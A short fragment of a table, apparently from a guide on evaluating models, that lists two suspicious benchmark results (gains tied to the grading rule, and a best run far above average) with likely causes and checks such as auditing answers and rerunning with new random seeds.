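| The gain depends on the marking program or the rule for cheating | Errors in the test that affect the two models differently | Audit passed and failed answers from both models |
| The best run is far above the average run | Luck, or large differences between random starts | Repeat the same settings with new random starts and an unused test |
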